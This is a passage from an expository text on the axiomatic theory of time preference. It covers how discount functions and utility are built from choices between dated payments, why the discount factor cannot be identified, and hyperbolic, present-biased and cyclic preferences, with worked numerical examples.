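Many models allow payments only at regular dates, such as once a year. The previous construction then breaks down, because no one can offer $100 in half a year, and $90 now may have no delay equivalent. The lecture slides *Intertemporal preferences* give a proof that varies the amount instead. For each x, let f(x) be the amount now that is as good as x one period later:

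(f(x), 0) ~ (x, 1).

For a positive x, this amount exists because x in a year is worse than x now but better than nothing. By continuity, some amount now between 0 and x is exactly as good as x in a year, and by monotonicity there is only one. For the person in the example, f(100) = 81 and f(81) = 65.61.

Applying f repeatedly handles longer delays. By stationarity, $100 in two years is as good as $81 in one year, which is as good as $65.61 now. In general, x after t years is as good as the amount that results from applying f to x t times. Any two dated outcomes therefore have present equivalents, and the person prefers the one with the larger present equivalent. What remains is to find a u that agrees with the formula, which means solving

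u(f(x)) = δu(x) for every x.

Applying f repeatedly to $100 gives a descending sequence, which runs $100, $81, $65.61, $53.14 and so on if f reduces each amount by 19 per cent. The sequence must approach zero. If it approached a positive amount, f would leave that amount unchanged, and the person would be as happy to receive it next year as now, contrary to impatience. The intervals between successive amounts therefore cover every positive amount up to $100.

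Between $81 and $100, u can be any continuous increasing curve with u(81) = δ and u(100) = 1. Every amount between $65.61 and $81 is f(z) for exactly one z between $81 and $100, so the equation requires its utility to be δu(z). Repeating this step extends u to each lower interval in turn, towards zero. The resulting function is continuous and increasing and solves the equation everywhere, so δ^t u(x) equals the utility of the present equivalent of (x, t). Ranking all dated outcomes by δ^t u(x) therefore gives the same order as the person's preferences.

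The curve on the top interval is arbitrary. With δ = 0.9, one economist could set u(90) = 0.91 and another u(90) = 0.99, and they would agree about every choice between yearly payments. Both would predict, for example, that she takes $90 now over $100 next year, since both numbers exceed 0.9, and $81 now over $90 next year, since 0.9 times either number is below 0.9. Yearly choices can't determine where u(90) lies between u(81) = 0.9 and u(100) = 1. Indifference between $90 now and $100 in half a year would fix u(90) at 0.949, but payments here are made only at yearly dates.

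The result that u is unique up to scale for a given δ therefore requires delays that can take any value. Manzini and Mariotti also state it for discrete dates, but it fails there because the two economists' utility functions are not multiples of each other. Shorter periods leave less freedom in choosing u. If payments can arrive every half-year, u(90) is fixed and the range where u is arbitrary shrinks to the amounts between $90 and $100.

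The construction allows f to reduce different amounts by different percentages. A person might give up 40 per cent of $10 to avoid a year's wait but only 10 per cent of $10,000, so that f(10) = 6 and f(10,000) = 9,000. This steeper discounting of small amounts violates none of the five axioms. It requires only that u(6) be 0.9 times u(10) and u(9,000) be 0.9 times u(10,000), so the same percentage change in money must change utility by a smaller percentage at low amounts than at high ones. A researcher who assumes that utility is proportional to money would mistake this pattern for a failure of exponential discounting rather than of that assumption.

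### Preferences that are nearly stationary

Real answers will never satisfy stationarity exactly, but *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* shows that small violations still leave discounting close to exponential. The result covers delays of whole periods and people who value a dated outcome at its amount times D(t). Suppose that x after t years is as good as y after t + s years. Under stationarity, x now would be as good as y after s years. The paper measures the violation by the factor by which one must multiply y to restore this indifference. If the factor always lies within about 5 per cent of 1, there is a constant δ such that D(t) stays within about 5 per cent of δ^t, however long the delay.

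The guarantee is strong because errors do not accumulate with time, but its condition is also strong. If the earlier weights 1, 0.7, 0.63 go on falling by 10 per cent a year, the correction factor is 0.63/0.7² ≈ 1.29 for every pair of positive delays, and 0.9^t overstates each delayed weight by the same 29 per cent. For the weights 1/(1 + 0.2t), which decline ever more slowly, the factor is 1.8 when t and s are both 10 years and about 5.8 when both are 50 years. It grows without limit, so no exponential function stays close to these weights over all delays, although the two can be hard to tell apart over a few years.

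### Undesirable outcomes

Fishburn and Rubinstein's original theorem also covers losses, for which the impatience axiom reverses. If x is negative and s < t, then (x, t) ≻ (x, s), so the person prefers to pay later. The axiom therefore excludes someone who would rather pay a fine today than pay the same sum next month, just to get it over with.

For losses, the construction changes only in sign. Let the reference be a bill of $100, and let λ(x) be the delay at which paying $100 is as bad as the smaller loss x now. If paying $95 now is as bad as paying $100 in a year, then λ(−95) = 1. Define u(x) = −δ^λ(x). By stationarity, the loss x after t years is as bad as paying $100 after t + λ(x) years. A person prefers to pay the $100 later, and a longer wait makes δ^(t + λ(x)) smaller and its negative larger, so δ^t u(x) again ranks the options correctly. In the construction for whole periods, f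 still moves every outcome towards zero, so it raises a loss, for example from −100 to −95.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2021), in *Preferences over Time and under Uncertainty*, define gains and losses without assuming that the dividing line is at zero. They call an outcome time-neutral if the person does not mind when it arrives, and measure gains and losses from there. They also list a common finding that people discount losses less than gains. The person in the example does so, since she gives up 19 per cent of a $100 gain to avoid a year's wait but accepts only a 5 per cent saving on a $100 bill for paying a year early. With δ = 0.9 for both, the difference goes into utility: u(81) = 0.9 and u(−95) = −0.9.

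An economist could equally well use δ = 0.9 for gains and δ = 0.95 for losses, with u(−95) = −0.95. The person's choices between single outcomes are consistent with both descriptions. Whatever the dates, she prefers any gain to nothing and nothing to any loss, so she is never indifferent between a gain and a loss, and her choices don't link the utility scale for gains to the one for losses.

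## Why single dated outcomes cannot fix the discount factor

Choices between single dated gains do not determine the discount factor. The construction of u from delay equivalents worked for any δ between 0 and 1. Similarly, whenever D(t)u(x) represents someone's preferences, other pairs of D and u represent the same preferences, whether or not D is exponential.

### Raising both functions to a power

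Suppose D(t)u(x) represents a person's preferences over gains, so she finds (x, t) at least as good as (y, s) exactly when D(t)u(x) ≥ D(s)u(y). Neither side is negative, so raising both to the same positive power c preserves their order. D^c and u^c therefore represent her preferences as well as D and u do. They also have the usual properties, since D(0)^c is still 1, u(0)^c is still 0, D^c falls with delay and u^c rises with the amount.

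If D(t) = δ^t, then D(t)^c = (δ^c)^t, which is exponential with discount factor δ^c. Setting c = ln δ′/ln δ replaces δ with another factor δ′. Benoît and Ok (2007) give this formula in *Delay aversion* and trace the result to Fishburn and Rubinstein.

The indifference between $81 now and $100 in a year fits both δ = 0.9 with u(x) = √x and δ = 0.81 with u(x) = x, since 0.9 × √100 = √81 and 0.81 × 100 = 81. The two versions rank every other pair of dated outcomes the same way, because 0.81^t x is the square of 0.9^t √x. The table adds a version with δ = 0.5.

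| Option | δ = 0.9, u(x) = √x | δ = 0.81, u(x) = x | δ = 0.5, u(x) = (x/100)^3.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| $81 now | 9 | 81 | 0.5 |
| $100 in one year | 9 | 81 | 0.5 |
| $80 now | 8.944 | 80 | 0.480 |
| $150 in three years | 8.928 | 79.72 | 0.474 |
| $120 in two years | 8.873 | 78.73 | 0.455 |

Every column puts the options in the same order, with the same tie. No further question about single gains could tell the columns apart.

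Provided that delays and amounts can take any value, the only changes to D and u that preserve the preferences are rescaling u and raising both functions to the same positive power. Suppose D₁(t)u₁(x) represents the same preferences as D(t)u(x). Then D₁(t)u₁(x) = F(D(t)u(x)) for some increasing function F. A year's delay multiplies D(t)u(x) by the same fraction whatever the amount, say 0.9, and must also multiply D₁(t)u₁(x) by a single fraction, say 0.81. F must therefore turn every fall of 10 per cent into a fall of 19 per cent, whether the starting value is 10 or 1,000. The same holds for the falls that other delays cause. The only increasing functions that turn equal proportional changes into equal proportional changes are F(z) = kz^c, with k and c positive. Hence u₁ = ku^c and D₁ = D^c.

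The power is easy to omit when restating the theorem. In an appendix, Anchugina and colleagues write that if two discounted-utility representations describe the same preferences, their utility functions are multiples of each other, and so are their discount functions. Squaring both functions in √x · 0.9^t gives a counterexample. The result, x · 0.81^t, represents the same preferences, but x is not a multiple of √x and 0.81^t is not a multiple of 0.9^t. The body of their paper gives the correct relation between discount functions, D₁ = D₂^c, in a result by Drazen Prelec about people whose impatience declines equally fast.

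### What the choices leave free and what they fix

Choices between single dated outcomes determine neither the discount factor nor the curvature of utility. Of the three utility functions in the table, one flattens out as amounts grow, one rises in a straight line, and one gets steeper. These choices therefore cannot show that an extra dollar matters less to a person as she gets more money.

Her present equivalents and delay equivalents are the same in all three versions because they are indifferences. Every column gives $79.72 as her present equivalent of $150 in three years.

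Her choices also determine whether D is exponential, because raising D to a positive power cannot change whether it is exponential. Squaring the weights 1, 0.7, 0.63 gives 1, 0.49, 0.397, so the weight still falls by a smaller fraction in the second year than in the first (19 per cent against 51). For the generalized hyperbolic family, D(t) = (1 + ht)^(−α/h), raising D to a power changes α but not h. If this family fits two people, their choices show which of them has the larger h, and so whose impatience declines more relative to its starting level. Their values of α cannot be compared in this way, because each person's choices are consistent with any positive α.

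After picking δ, the economist can choose only the scale of u and, if payments can arrive only at whole periods, its shape on one interval.

All this assumes that a delay removes the same fraction of utility from every amount. Ericson and Noor (2015), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, drop that requirement and allow a discount function D(x, t) that depends on the amount. The economist can then choose a whole curve instead of a single number. Take the person in the table, let $100 be the largest amount, and give (x, t) the value e^(−z²/10), where z is the delay in years at which $100 is as good as (x, t). A shorter wait gives a higher value, so this ranks everything correctly. But a year's delay leaves 90 per cent of the utility of $100 and only 74 per cent of the utility of $81. An economist using these values would report that the person discounts small amounts more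 steeply, and one using the table would report that she does not, although both would predict the same choices. Requiring one D for all amounts rules out the first description when the second is available, and leaves only the power to be chosen.

### Comparing people

Suppose Ann is indifferent between x in t years and 0.81^t x now, and Ben is indifferent between x in t years and 0.9^t x now. An economist can assign Ann a discount factor of 0.95, with u(x) = x^0.24, and Ben one of 0.5, with u(x) = x^6.58. Both descriptions fit the choices exactly, and Ann has the higher discount factor even though she gives up more money to avoid every wait. Benoît and Ok conclude that comparing people by their discount factors is not meaningful on this evidence.

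We can still compare Ann's and Ben's patience, since whenever Ann would wait for a larger payment, Ben would too. Benoît and Ok use preferences of this kind in their definition of delay aversion. One person is more delay averse than another if, whenever the second prefers an increase in consumption at an earlier date to an increase at a later one, the first does too, given the same consumption otherwise. The definition does not use δ or u, so it also applies to people who do not discount exponentially.

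Benoît and Ok argue that discount factors can mislead even when choices fix them, as choices among streams can. Suppose two people each have $100 to spend over this year and next, with no interest. One has δ = 0.9 and u(x) = x, and spends everything now. The other has δ = 0.81 and u(x) = √x, and keeps $39.62 for next year. The second person saves more despite her lower discount factor, because the curvature of her utility makes her prefer to spread her spending. Benoît and Ok prove that, among exponential discounters, a more delay-averse person must have a lower discount factor, but this example shows that the converse fails.

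Adding up the utilities of several people raises the same difficulty. In an example of Jackson and Yariv's that Anchugina and colleagues retell, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and they have the same utility function. A household that adds their discounted utilities prefers 10 units of utility for each today to 15 for each tomorrow, by 20 to 19.5, but prefers the 15 if both options are delayed by a day or more. Constantine's choices between single payments fit a discount factor of 0.8 equally well if his utility is raised to the power 0.32. The totals become 12.10 for today and 13.91 for tomorrow, so the household waits. Both members now have a discount factor of 0.8, so the household also waits at every later date and its preference no longer reverses. The household's bias towards the present therefore depends on assuming that the two share a utility function,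 which choices between dated outcomes cannot justify.

### Estimates that assume a utility function

Calculating a discount weight from a measured indifference requires a utility function, and early studies, according to Ericson and Noor, assumed that u was linear. If someone is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year, linear utility gives D(1) = 0.81, an annual discount rate of 23 per cent, while square-root utility gives D(1) = 0.9 and a rate of 11 per cent. Ericson and Noor report that linear utility typically produces implausibly high rates, which is why researchers began looking for ways to estimate D and the curvature of u together.

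If u(x) = x^a, then δ^t x^a ranks dated outcomes exactly as (δ^(1/a))^t x does, so choices between them reveal only δ^(1/a), not δ or a separately. A thousand more questions of this kind might narrow the estimate of δ^(1/a) from between 0.78 and 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82, but every value of a would still be possible. Sun (2023), in *Measuring Preferences Over Intertemporal Profiles*, notes that most methods of measuring preferences over time use single dated outcomes and therefore cannot identify even this two-parameter model without assuming linear utility.

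Comparing two people's discount factors requires a weaker assumption. If Ann and Ben have the same utility function, whatever it is, then Ann's discount factor is 0.81^c and Ben's is 0.9^c for the same c, so Ben's is higher. Benoît and Ok wrote in 2007 that, to their knowledge, every experimental study estimating personal discount rates assumed that its participants shared a utility function for money. Dated outcomes can partly test this assumption. If two people share a utility function, one person's delay equivalents must be a constant multiple of the other's. Ann's are one year for $81 and two years for $65.61, and Ben's are two years and four years, so they could share a utility function. They could not if Ben's were two years and three years. But answers that pass the test fit equally well with different utility functions. Benoît and Ok also ask what could justify the assumption in a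 study of why one country is wealthier than another. If the countries' citizens may differ at all, it is arbitrary to let them differ only in their discount factors.

### Why bargaining outcomes do not change

Some economic predictions depend only on the ranking of dated outcomes, so the choice of δ doesn't affect them. For example, suppose two players with the preferences in the table take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, with one year between proposals. In equilibrium, the proposer offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting and becoming the proposer a year later. If the proposer's share is m, then 1 − m now must be as good as m in a year.

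With δ = 0.9 and square-root utility, this means √(1 − m) = 0.9√m, or 1 − m = 0.81m after squaring. Linear utility with δ = 0.81 gives the same equation directly. In both cases m = 1/1.81, so the proposer gets about 55 per cent of the dollar. Binmore and colleagues remark that anyone who starts from the players' preferences can choose the discount factors arbitrarily.

The conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium should not depend on the choice of version either. Concave utility (a curve that never gets steeper) is sufficient, but utility is not concave in the version with δ = 0.5 and is concave in the other two, although all three describe the same players. Binmore and colleagues mention a weaker condition, concavity of the logarithm of u, that avoids this problem. Raising u to a power only multiplies its logarithm by a positive constant, so the condition holds for every version or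 for none. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, extends the analysis to general time preferences and finds that a weak form of present bias is enough for a unique equilibrium with no wasteful delay.

Changing u while keeping δ fixed, by contrast, changes the players' preferences and hence the outcome. If both players have δ = 0.9 and linear utility, the one who responds first gets 47 per cent of the dollar. If that player has square-root utility instead and nothing else changes, the share falls to 30 per cent. Alvin Roth showed in 1985 that a player's share falls as his utility becomes more concave, and he interpreted this as a disadvantage of risk aversion. But the model contains no risk, and Benoît and Ok show that the result is about aversion to delay. With δ = 0.9, a player with square-root utility gives up 19 per cent of a payment to avoid a year's wait,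 while a player with linear utility gives up 10 per cent.

### A question with two payments

Choices involving more than one payment can distinguish the versions if the person values a stream by adding up the discounted utilities of its payments. For example, let z be the amount that, paid both now and in a year, would be as good to her as $100 now. Under the first version, √z + 0.9√z = 10, so z is about $27.70. Under the second, z + 0.81z = 100, so z is about $55.25.

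The answers differ because raising each term of a sum to a power is not the same as raising the sum to that power. With square-root utility, two small payments are worth much more than one payment of the same total, so a total of only $55.40 matches $100 now. With linear utility, splitting the money brings no advantage, and the total has to be $110.50 to make up for the wait. If u is a power function, every answer between zero and $100 per payment corresponds to exactly one version. An answer of $40 per payment, for example, would mean u(x) is proportional to x^0.68 and δ is about 0.87.

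## Constructing a discount function when stationarity fails

A person who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year, violates stationarity. The formula D(t)u(x) may still describe her preferences. Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem for this case still assumes weak order, monotonicity, continuity and impatience, but uses the Thomsen condition in place of stationarity.

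### The Thomsen condition

The condition concerns three amounts, x, y and z, and three delays, r, t and s. If x after t is as good as y after s, and y after r is as good as z after t, then x after r must be as good as z after s.

Suppose that r is today, t is in one year and s is in three years. Increasing x to y exactly compensates a person for waiting from year one to year three, and increasing y to z exactly compensates them for waiting from today to year one. Under the Thomsen condition, increasing x to z then exactly compensates them for waiting from today to year three. Here the person is compensated for the last two years before the first. Transitivity already covers compensation in calendar order, and the Thomsen condition adds that reversing the order doesn't change the final amount.

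Anyone whose choices fit the formula satisfies the condition. For positive amounts, the two indifferences mean that D(t)u(x) = D(s)u(y) and D(r)u(y) = D(t)u(z). Multiplying these equations gives D(t)D(r)u(x)u(y) = D(s)D(t)u(y)u(z). Dividing both sides by D(t)u(y), which is positive, leaves D(r)u(x) = D(s)u(z), so (x, r) ~ (z, s).

Manzini and Mariotti doubt that the condition is much more compelling on reflection than stationarity. But it is far weaker, because it holds for all preferences that fit D(t)u(x), not just exponential discounting.

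The converse, from the condition to the formula, needs delays that can take any value. Manzini and Mariotti state the theorem with a requirement only on amounts, which must fill an interval, but a case with yearly payments shows that this is not enough. Suppose a payment in two years is always worth a quarter of its amount now, and payments in one year have these present equivalents:

| Payment in one year | $36 | $50 | $80 | $100 |
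|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present equivalent | $21 | $25 | $36 | $50 |

Suppose also that quadrupling any payment quadruples its present equivalent. The Thomsen condition then holds, because reducing an amount for a one-year delay and then for a two-year delay gives the same result as reducing it in the opposite order. But no D and u fit her preferences. Since $100 in a year is worth $50 now, $50 in a year is worth $25 now, and $100 in two years is also worth $25 now, D(2) must equal D(1)². Then $80 in two years should be worth $21 now, the result of two successive one-year reductions, but she values it at $20.

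### Building both functions in equal steps

When delays can take any value, an experimenter can build D and u together. Suppose a person gives four answers, with delays in years:

- ($100, 0) ~ ($200, 1)
- ($200, 0) ~ ($400, 1)
- ($100, 1) ~ ($200, 3)
- ($100, 3) ~ ($200, 7)

In the first two answers, the same wait, from now to one year, offsets a rise from $100 to $200 and a rise from $200 to $400. Under the formula, both rises therefore multiply utility by the same factor, 1/D(1). The rise from $100 to $200 makes up for moving the payment from now to year one, from year one to year three, and from year three to year seven, so D must fall by the same factor over each of these intervals.

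| Delay in years | D(t), writing k for D(1) | With k = 0.5 | With k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | k | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | k² | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 7 | k³ | 0.125 | 0.512 |

The economist can choose k freely, because raising D and u to the same positive power doesn't change any choice between single dated outcomes. With k = 0.5, D(t) = 1/(1 + t) fits every measured delay, and u(x) = x fits the three amounts. With k = 0.8, each doubling of the amount raises utility by only a quarter.

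The answers so far do not test the formula, which would have fitted other numbers in the same order just as well. But given ($100, 1) ~ ($200, 3) and ($200, 0) ~ ($400, 1), the Thomsen condition requires that ($100, 0) ~ ($400, 3). If the person instead says that $100 now is as good as $350 in three years, no choice of k, and no other D and u, will reproduce her answers.

A person with stationary preferences who gave the first answer would also give ($100, 1) ~ ($200, 2) and ($100, 2) ~ ($200, 3). Her equal steps would fall at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, so D would equal 1, k, k² and k³ at those delays, which is exponential discounting.

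Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), in *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects*, call the middle delay of two equal steps a midpoint. For the person above, one year is the midpoint between now and three years, whereas for an exponential discounter the midpoint is always the average. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that D(t)u(x) follows from the hexagon condition, which is slightly weaker than Thomsen's, if both amounts and delays fill intervals. The hexagon condition requires only that midpoints measured with different amounts agree. Since one year is the midpoint between now and three years when measured with $100 and $200, it must also be the midpoint when measured with $200 and $400, so ($200, 1) ~ ($400, 3).

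Steeper discounting of small amounts can violate this requirement. The utility function can account for the effect if it is the same at every delay. But suppose that doubling either $100 or $200 makes up for moving the payment from now to year one. Suppose also that doubling $100 makes up for moving it from year one to year three, while doubling $200 makes up for moving it from year one to year five. Year one is then the midpoint between now and year three when $100 is doubled, but between now and year five when $200 is doubled, so the formula fails.

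To find D between the measured delays, the experimenter looks for a delay s and an amount w such that $100 now is as good as w after s, and w now is as good as $200 after s. As s grows from zero to a year, the later amount that matches $100 now rises from $100 to $200, while the present equivalent of $200 after s falls from $200 to $100. The two are equal at exactly one delay, where D(s)² = D(1) = k, so D(s) = √k. If D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and u(x) = x, this delay is about five months and w is $141.42. Repeating the procedure gives as many points as she wants, and continuity determines D at the remaining delays. If payments could be made only at yearly dates, she could not find even the first of these intermediate points.

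### Generalised hyperbolic discounting

In 1992, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec further assumed that when a smaller and a larger payment are equally good, the delay of the larger is a linear function of the delay of the smaller. This assumption determines the whole discount function. Suppose someone is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in one year, and between $50 in 10 years and $100 in 21 years. Under stationarity, $50 in 10 years would instead be as good as $100 in 11 years. With the linear assumption, these two indifferences imply that $50 in s years is as good as $100 in 1 + 2s years.

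In general, suppose that receiving x now is as good as receiving y after a delay of t, and that receiving x after a delay of s is as good as receiving y after a delay of t + ks, where k may depend on the amounts x and y. The discount function D then follows in four steps.

1. Under D(t)u(x), the indifferences give u(x) = D(t)u(y) and D(s)u(x) = D(t + ks)u(y). Hence D(s)D(t) = D(t + ks), so k depends on the amounts only through t. Write it k(t).
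2. Swapping s and t leaves D(s)D(t) unchanged. Since D never takes the same value twice, t + k(t)s = s + k(s)t. Rearranging gives (k(t) − 1)/t = (k(s) − 1)/s for all s and t, so this ratio is a constant, h.
3. Hence k(t) = 1 + ht, and the larger payment's delay is s + t + hst. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, call this expression the delay function of the generalised hyperbola.
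4. Since 1 + h(s + t + hst) = (1 + hs)(1 + ht), multiplying two values of D means multiplying the corresponding values of 1 + ht. The only decreasing functions that behave this way are negative powers, so D(t) = (1 + ht)^(−α/h) for some positive α.

In the example, t = 1 and s = 10, so 21 = 11 + 10h and h = 1. The discount function is (1 + t)^(−α). Raising discount factors and utilities to the same positive power leaves preferences unchanged, so we can set α = 1, which gives 1/(1 + t) again. The theory now predicts that $50 in 4 years is as good as $100 in 9. If a person answers 7 years instead of 9, no generalised hyperbola fits their preferences, although some other D might. If h is zero, the delays add and discounting is exponential.

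A person's first few answers may not show which family of discount functions fits them. Bleichrodt and colleagues study the family D(t) = exp(−rt^c), for which multiplying all delays by the same factor multiplies the midpoint by that factor too. If one year is the midpoint between now and three years, then two years is the midpoint between now and six. With c of about 0.63, this function fits equal steps at 0, 1 and 3 years exactly as well as 1/(1 + t) does. The next equal step distinguishes them, coming at 5.7 years for this function and at 7 for the hyperbola.

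Bleichrodt and colleagues also show that weak order, continuity, monotonicity, impatience and the condition about time units together imply D(t)u(x), so earlier users of this family did not need to assume the formula. Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer the family for fitting individuals because, unlike the generalised hyperbola, it allows impatience to increase with delay, as it does for some people. This happens when c is above 1.

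### Decreasing impatience

Prelec (2004), in *Decreasing Impatience*, identifies the property that makes hyperbolas useful. Suppose a person is indifferent between x at time t and a larger payment y at a later time s. She has decreasing impatience if adding the same delay to both payments always makes y at least as good as x. If D(t)u(x) represents her preferences, this means that D(s + d)/D(t + d) is at least D(s)/D(t) for every added delay d. Equivalently, the logarithm of D is convex, so each successive fall in D by the same proportion takes at least as long as the one before. In the example, these falls take one, two and four years.

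Raising D to a power only multiplies its logarithm by a constant, so whether impatience is decreasing does not depend on the free power. It also does not depend on how impatient a person is overall. Someone with an exponential discount factor of 0.2 is very impatient, but their impatience does not decrease with delay.

Prelec ranks people by how far they depart from stationarity, and he justifies the ranking by its effect on plans. Suppose a person with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and u(x) = x will choose in one year between $50 at once and $90 a year later. Today she prefers the $90, since 90/3 = 30 and 50/2 = 25. But if she applies the same D from the day of choice, in a year she will compare $50 with 90/2 = 45 and take the $50. Now suppose she can commit today to $85 in two years and three months. This is less money than the $90 and arrives later, but its value today is about 26, more than the 25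 for the $50. If she foresees her later choice, she commits to the $85. If she does not, she plans to take the $90 but then takes the $50. An exponential discounter would neither commit to the $85 nor plan to take the $90 and then switch to the $50.

Prelec proves that one person's discount function permits more such inferior choices than another's exactly when its logarithm is a more convex curve. For generalised hyperbolas, this means a larger h. Other measures can give a different ranking, as he shows with three hyperbolas that have h equal to 1, 2 and 3 and initial discount rates of 8, 6 and 4. The first is the most convex, and the second has the discount rate that drops fastest, but the third permits the most inferior choices, although it starts with the lowest discount rate.

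Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Alan Miller characterised decreasing impatience in 2023. They showed that every discount function with this property is a geometric average of functions that have one discount rate up to some date and a lower rate afterwards.

Some people favour immediate payments without having decreasing impatience throughout. If the weights for years zero to three are 1, 0.7, 0.63 and 0.5, the weight falls by 30 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and about 21 per cent in the third. Impatience therefore rises after the second year, but no wait that starts later reduces the weight by a larger fraction than a wait of the same length that starts now. Ok and Masatlioglu define present bias using only comparisons with the present, so their definition covers this person. Anchugina and colleagues use a stricter definition, which compares any two starting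 dates, and show that it is equivalent to strictly decreasing impatience whenever D(t)u(x) represents preferences.

Chakraborty's "Present Bias" (2021) builds a theory on the weaker idea without assuming the Thomsen condition. His axiom is that if y after some delay is at least as good as x now, it remains so when both are postponed equally. He shows that such a person behaves as though she had a set of utility functions, all with the same constant discount factor, and valued each dated outcome at its lowest present equivalent under these functions. He interprets this as caution by someone who is uncertain about her future tastes.

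Suppose she has two such utility functions and values each payment at the lower of the two amounts they give. Under the first, each year's delay removes 10 per cent of any amount. Under the second, $110 in a year is worth $102 now, $102 in a year is worth $86.50, and $100 in a year is worth $85. The lower value of $110 in a year is $99, so she takes $100 now instead. With a year added to both payments, the lower values are $86.50 for the $110 and $85 for the $100, so she waits for the $110. Each function is stationary by itself, but her choice reverses because the lower value of the $110 comes from the first function before the added delay and from the second after it. Adding the same delay to both payments can only reverse her choice in favour of the larger payment. If a later payment is worth more than an immediate one at its lowest value, it is worth more under both functions, and each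 function keeps that ranking after the delay.

### Preferences that form cycles

Every formula so far gives each dated outcome a single value, so none can describe the person who prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. Ok and Masatlioglu give a formula that can. She ranks (x, t) above (y, s) when

U(x) > U(y) + φ(s, t).

U is a utility function for amounts, and φ(s, t) adjusts for the two dates. The adjustment is negative when y arrives later than x and zero when the payments arrive together. Swapping the dates reverses its sign, so φ(t, s) = −φ(s, t). The D(t)u(x) formula is the special case in which U = log u and φ(s, t) = log(D(s)/D(t)).

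To fit the cycle, let U be the logarithm of the amount and let φ depend only on the gap between the payments. Suppose a one-week gap multiplies the later amount by 0.85 and a two-week gap multiplies it by 0.38. Then $250 in two weeks is worth $95 when compared with $100 today, but $212.50 when compared with $200 next week, and $200 next week is worth $170 when compared with $100 today.

The axioms weaken transitivity by allowing only cycles that involve at least three dates. Rankings of amounts on a single date must be transitive and the same for every date. Larger and earlier payments are better, and some amount of money can always compensate for a delay. Two further conditions keep amount and delay separate. Suppose $10 now is as good as $20 tomorrow, and $30 now is as good as $70 tomorrow. Then, if $20 on some date is as good as $70 on another, $10 on the first date must be as good as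 $30 on the second. Also, if a chain of indifferences leads from one amount back to itself, the same chain of dates must lead every amount back to itself. This excludes the earlier case with yearly payments, in which the chain leads from $100 back to $100 but from $80 to $84. A last, technical condition rules out irregular sets of outcomes that no ordinary model produces.

Transitivity is equivalent to the equation φ(r, t) = φ(r, s) + φ(s, t), so the adjustment for a long gap is the sum of the adjustments for its parts. Taking the present as the middle date shows that φ(s, t) is the difference between a number for s and a number for t, which gives the form D(t)u(x). Stationarity alone makes φ depend only on the length of the gap, as in the cycle above. If both hold, the adjustment is proportional to the length of the gap, so each period multiplies value by the same factor and discounting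 is exponential. In the example, a one-week factor of 0.85 would imply a two-week factor of 0.72 instead of 0.38.

### Similar amounts and similar dates

Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, doubts that people weigh amount against delay at all in many of these choices, and proposes a procedure instead. If one payment is both larger and earlier, the person takes it. Otherwise, if the dates seem similar but the amounts do not, she takes the larger payment, and if only the amounts seem similar, she takes the earlier one. If none of these conditions holds, she uses some other rule, which Rubinstein leaves unspecified. Such a person may be impatient today and patient about the distant future, because today and next year seem different to her, while ten and eleven years from now seem similar.

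Rubinstein looked for choices that this procedure explains and decreasing impatience does not. In one experiment, 222 students chose between $467.00 on 17 June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55 per cent waited. Another 234 chose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and 46 per cent waited. Consider a student with decreasing impatience and concave utility who refuses to wait a day for 39 cents in June 2005. She should also refuse on every earlier day, when she is at least as impatient, and at every higher sum, when 39 cents adds no more utility. She should therefore require more than 365 × $0.39 = $142.35 to wait a year, and so refuse the $140.07 offered in the first question.

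If every student fitted this description, the share who waited for a year could exceed the share who waited for a day only by chance. Rubinstein puts the probability of a result like his at about 3 per cent if students chose at random. Each student saw only one of the questions, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether any particular student broke the rule.

In another experiment, students imagined buying a stereo system. One question offered them $2 off for accepting a one-day delay in 60 days' time, and another offered $120 off for accepting a 60-day delay starting the next day. Of the 81 who answered both, 20 refused the one-day delay but accepted the 60-day one, which decreasing impatience forbids, and 10 did the opposite. In a third experiment, 54 per cent of 145 students preferred $997 on 1 November to $1,000 on 1 December. But of 164 students in an earlier round, including 81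 of the 145, only 34 per cent preferred four payments of $997 to four of $1,000 that each arrived a month later. Someone with decreasing impatience who adds up discounted utilities and gives up $3 to advance the last payment should also give up $3 to advance each earlier one.

No student's reward depended on the answers. An increasingly impatient person could also give the answers in the first two experiments without violating transitivity, but the similarity procedure leads naturally to a cycle. Suppose someone always ignores 39 cents and so refuses to wait one more day for it. She prefers $467.00 today to $467.39 tomorrow, $467.39 tomorrow to $467.78 the day after, and so on, until she reaches $609.35 in a year. She also prefers $609.35 to $607.07 on the same day. If she would still choose $607.07 in a year over $467.00 today, her preferences are cyclical. Rubinstein accepts that his procedure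 may conflict with transitivity.

### Divided and undivided delays

Daniel Read proposed another explanation in 2001, which he called subadditive discounting. People discount more over a delay when they consider it in parts than when they consider it whole. Suppose someone treats $100 a year later as worth $80, whatever the starting date, but $100 two years later as worth $75. Discounting one year at a time would reduce the $100 to $80 and then to $64.

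Her present equivalents look like decreasing impatience because they imply an average loss of 20 per cent a year over one year and about 13 per cent a year over two. Yet she is no more patient about a year that starts later. An experimenter can distinguish her pattern from decreasing impatience by keeping the interval's length fixed and changing only its starting date. According to Manzini and Mariotti, Read's evidence also showed no decrease in impatience, since discount rates stayed constant or rose as the starting date moved later.

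Such a person can also choose in a cycle. She prefers $70 now to $82 in a year, which she values at $65.60 now. She prefers $82 in a year to $100 in two years, which she values the same as $80 in a year. But she prefers $100 in two years to $70 now. Ok and Masatlioglu's cycle runs the other way, because a long wait reduces value by more than its parts do together. Their 2003 paper describes subadditivity in that sense, although their formula allows either direction.

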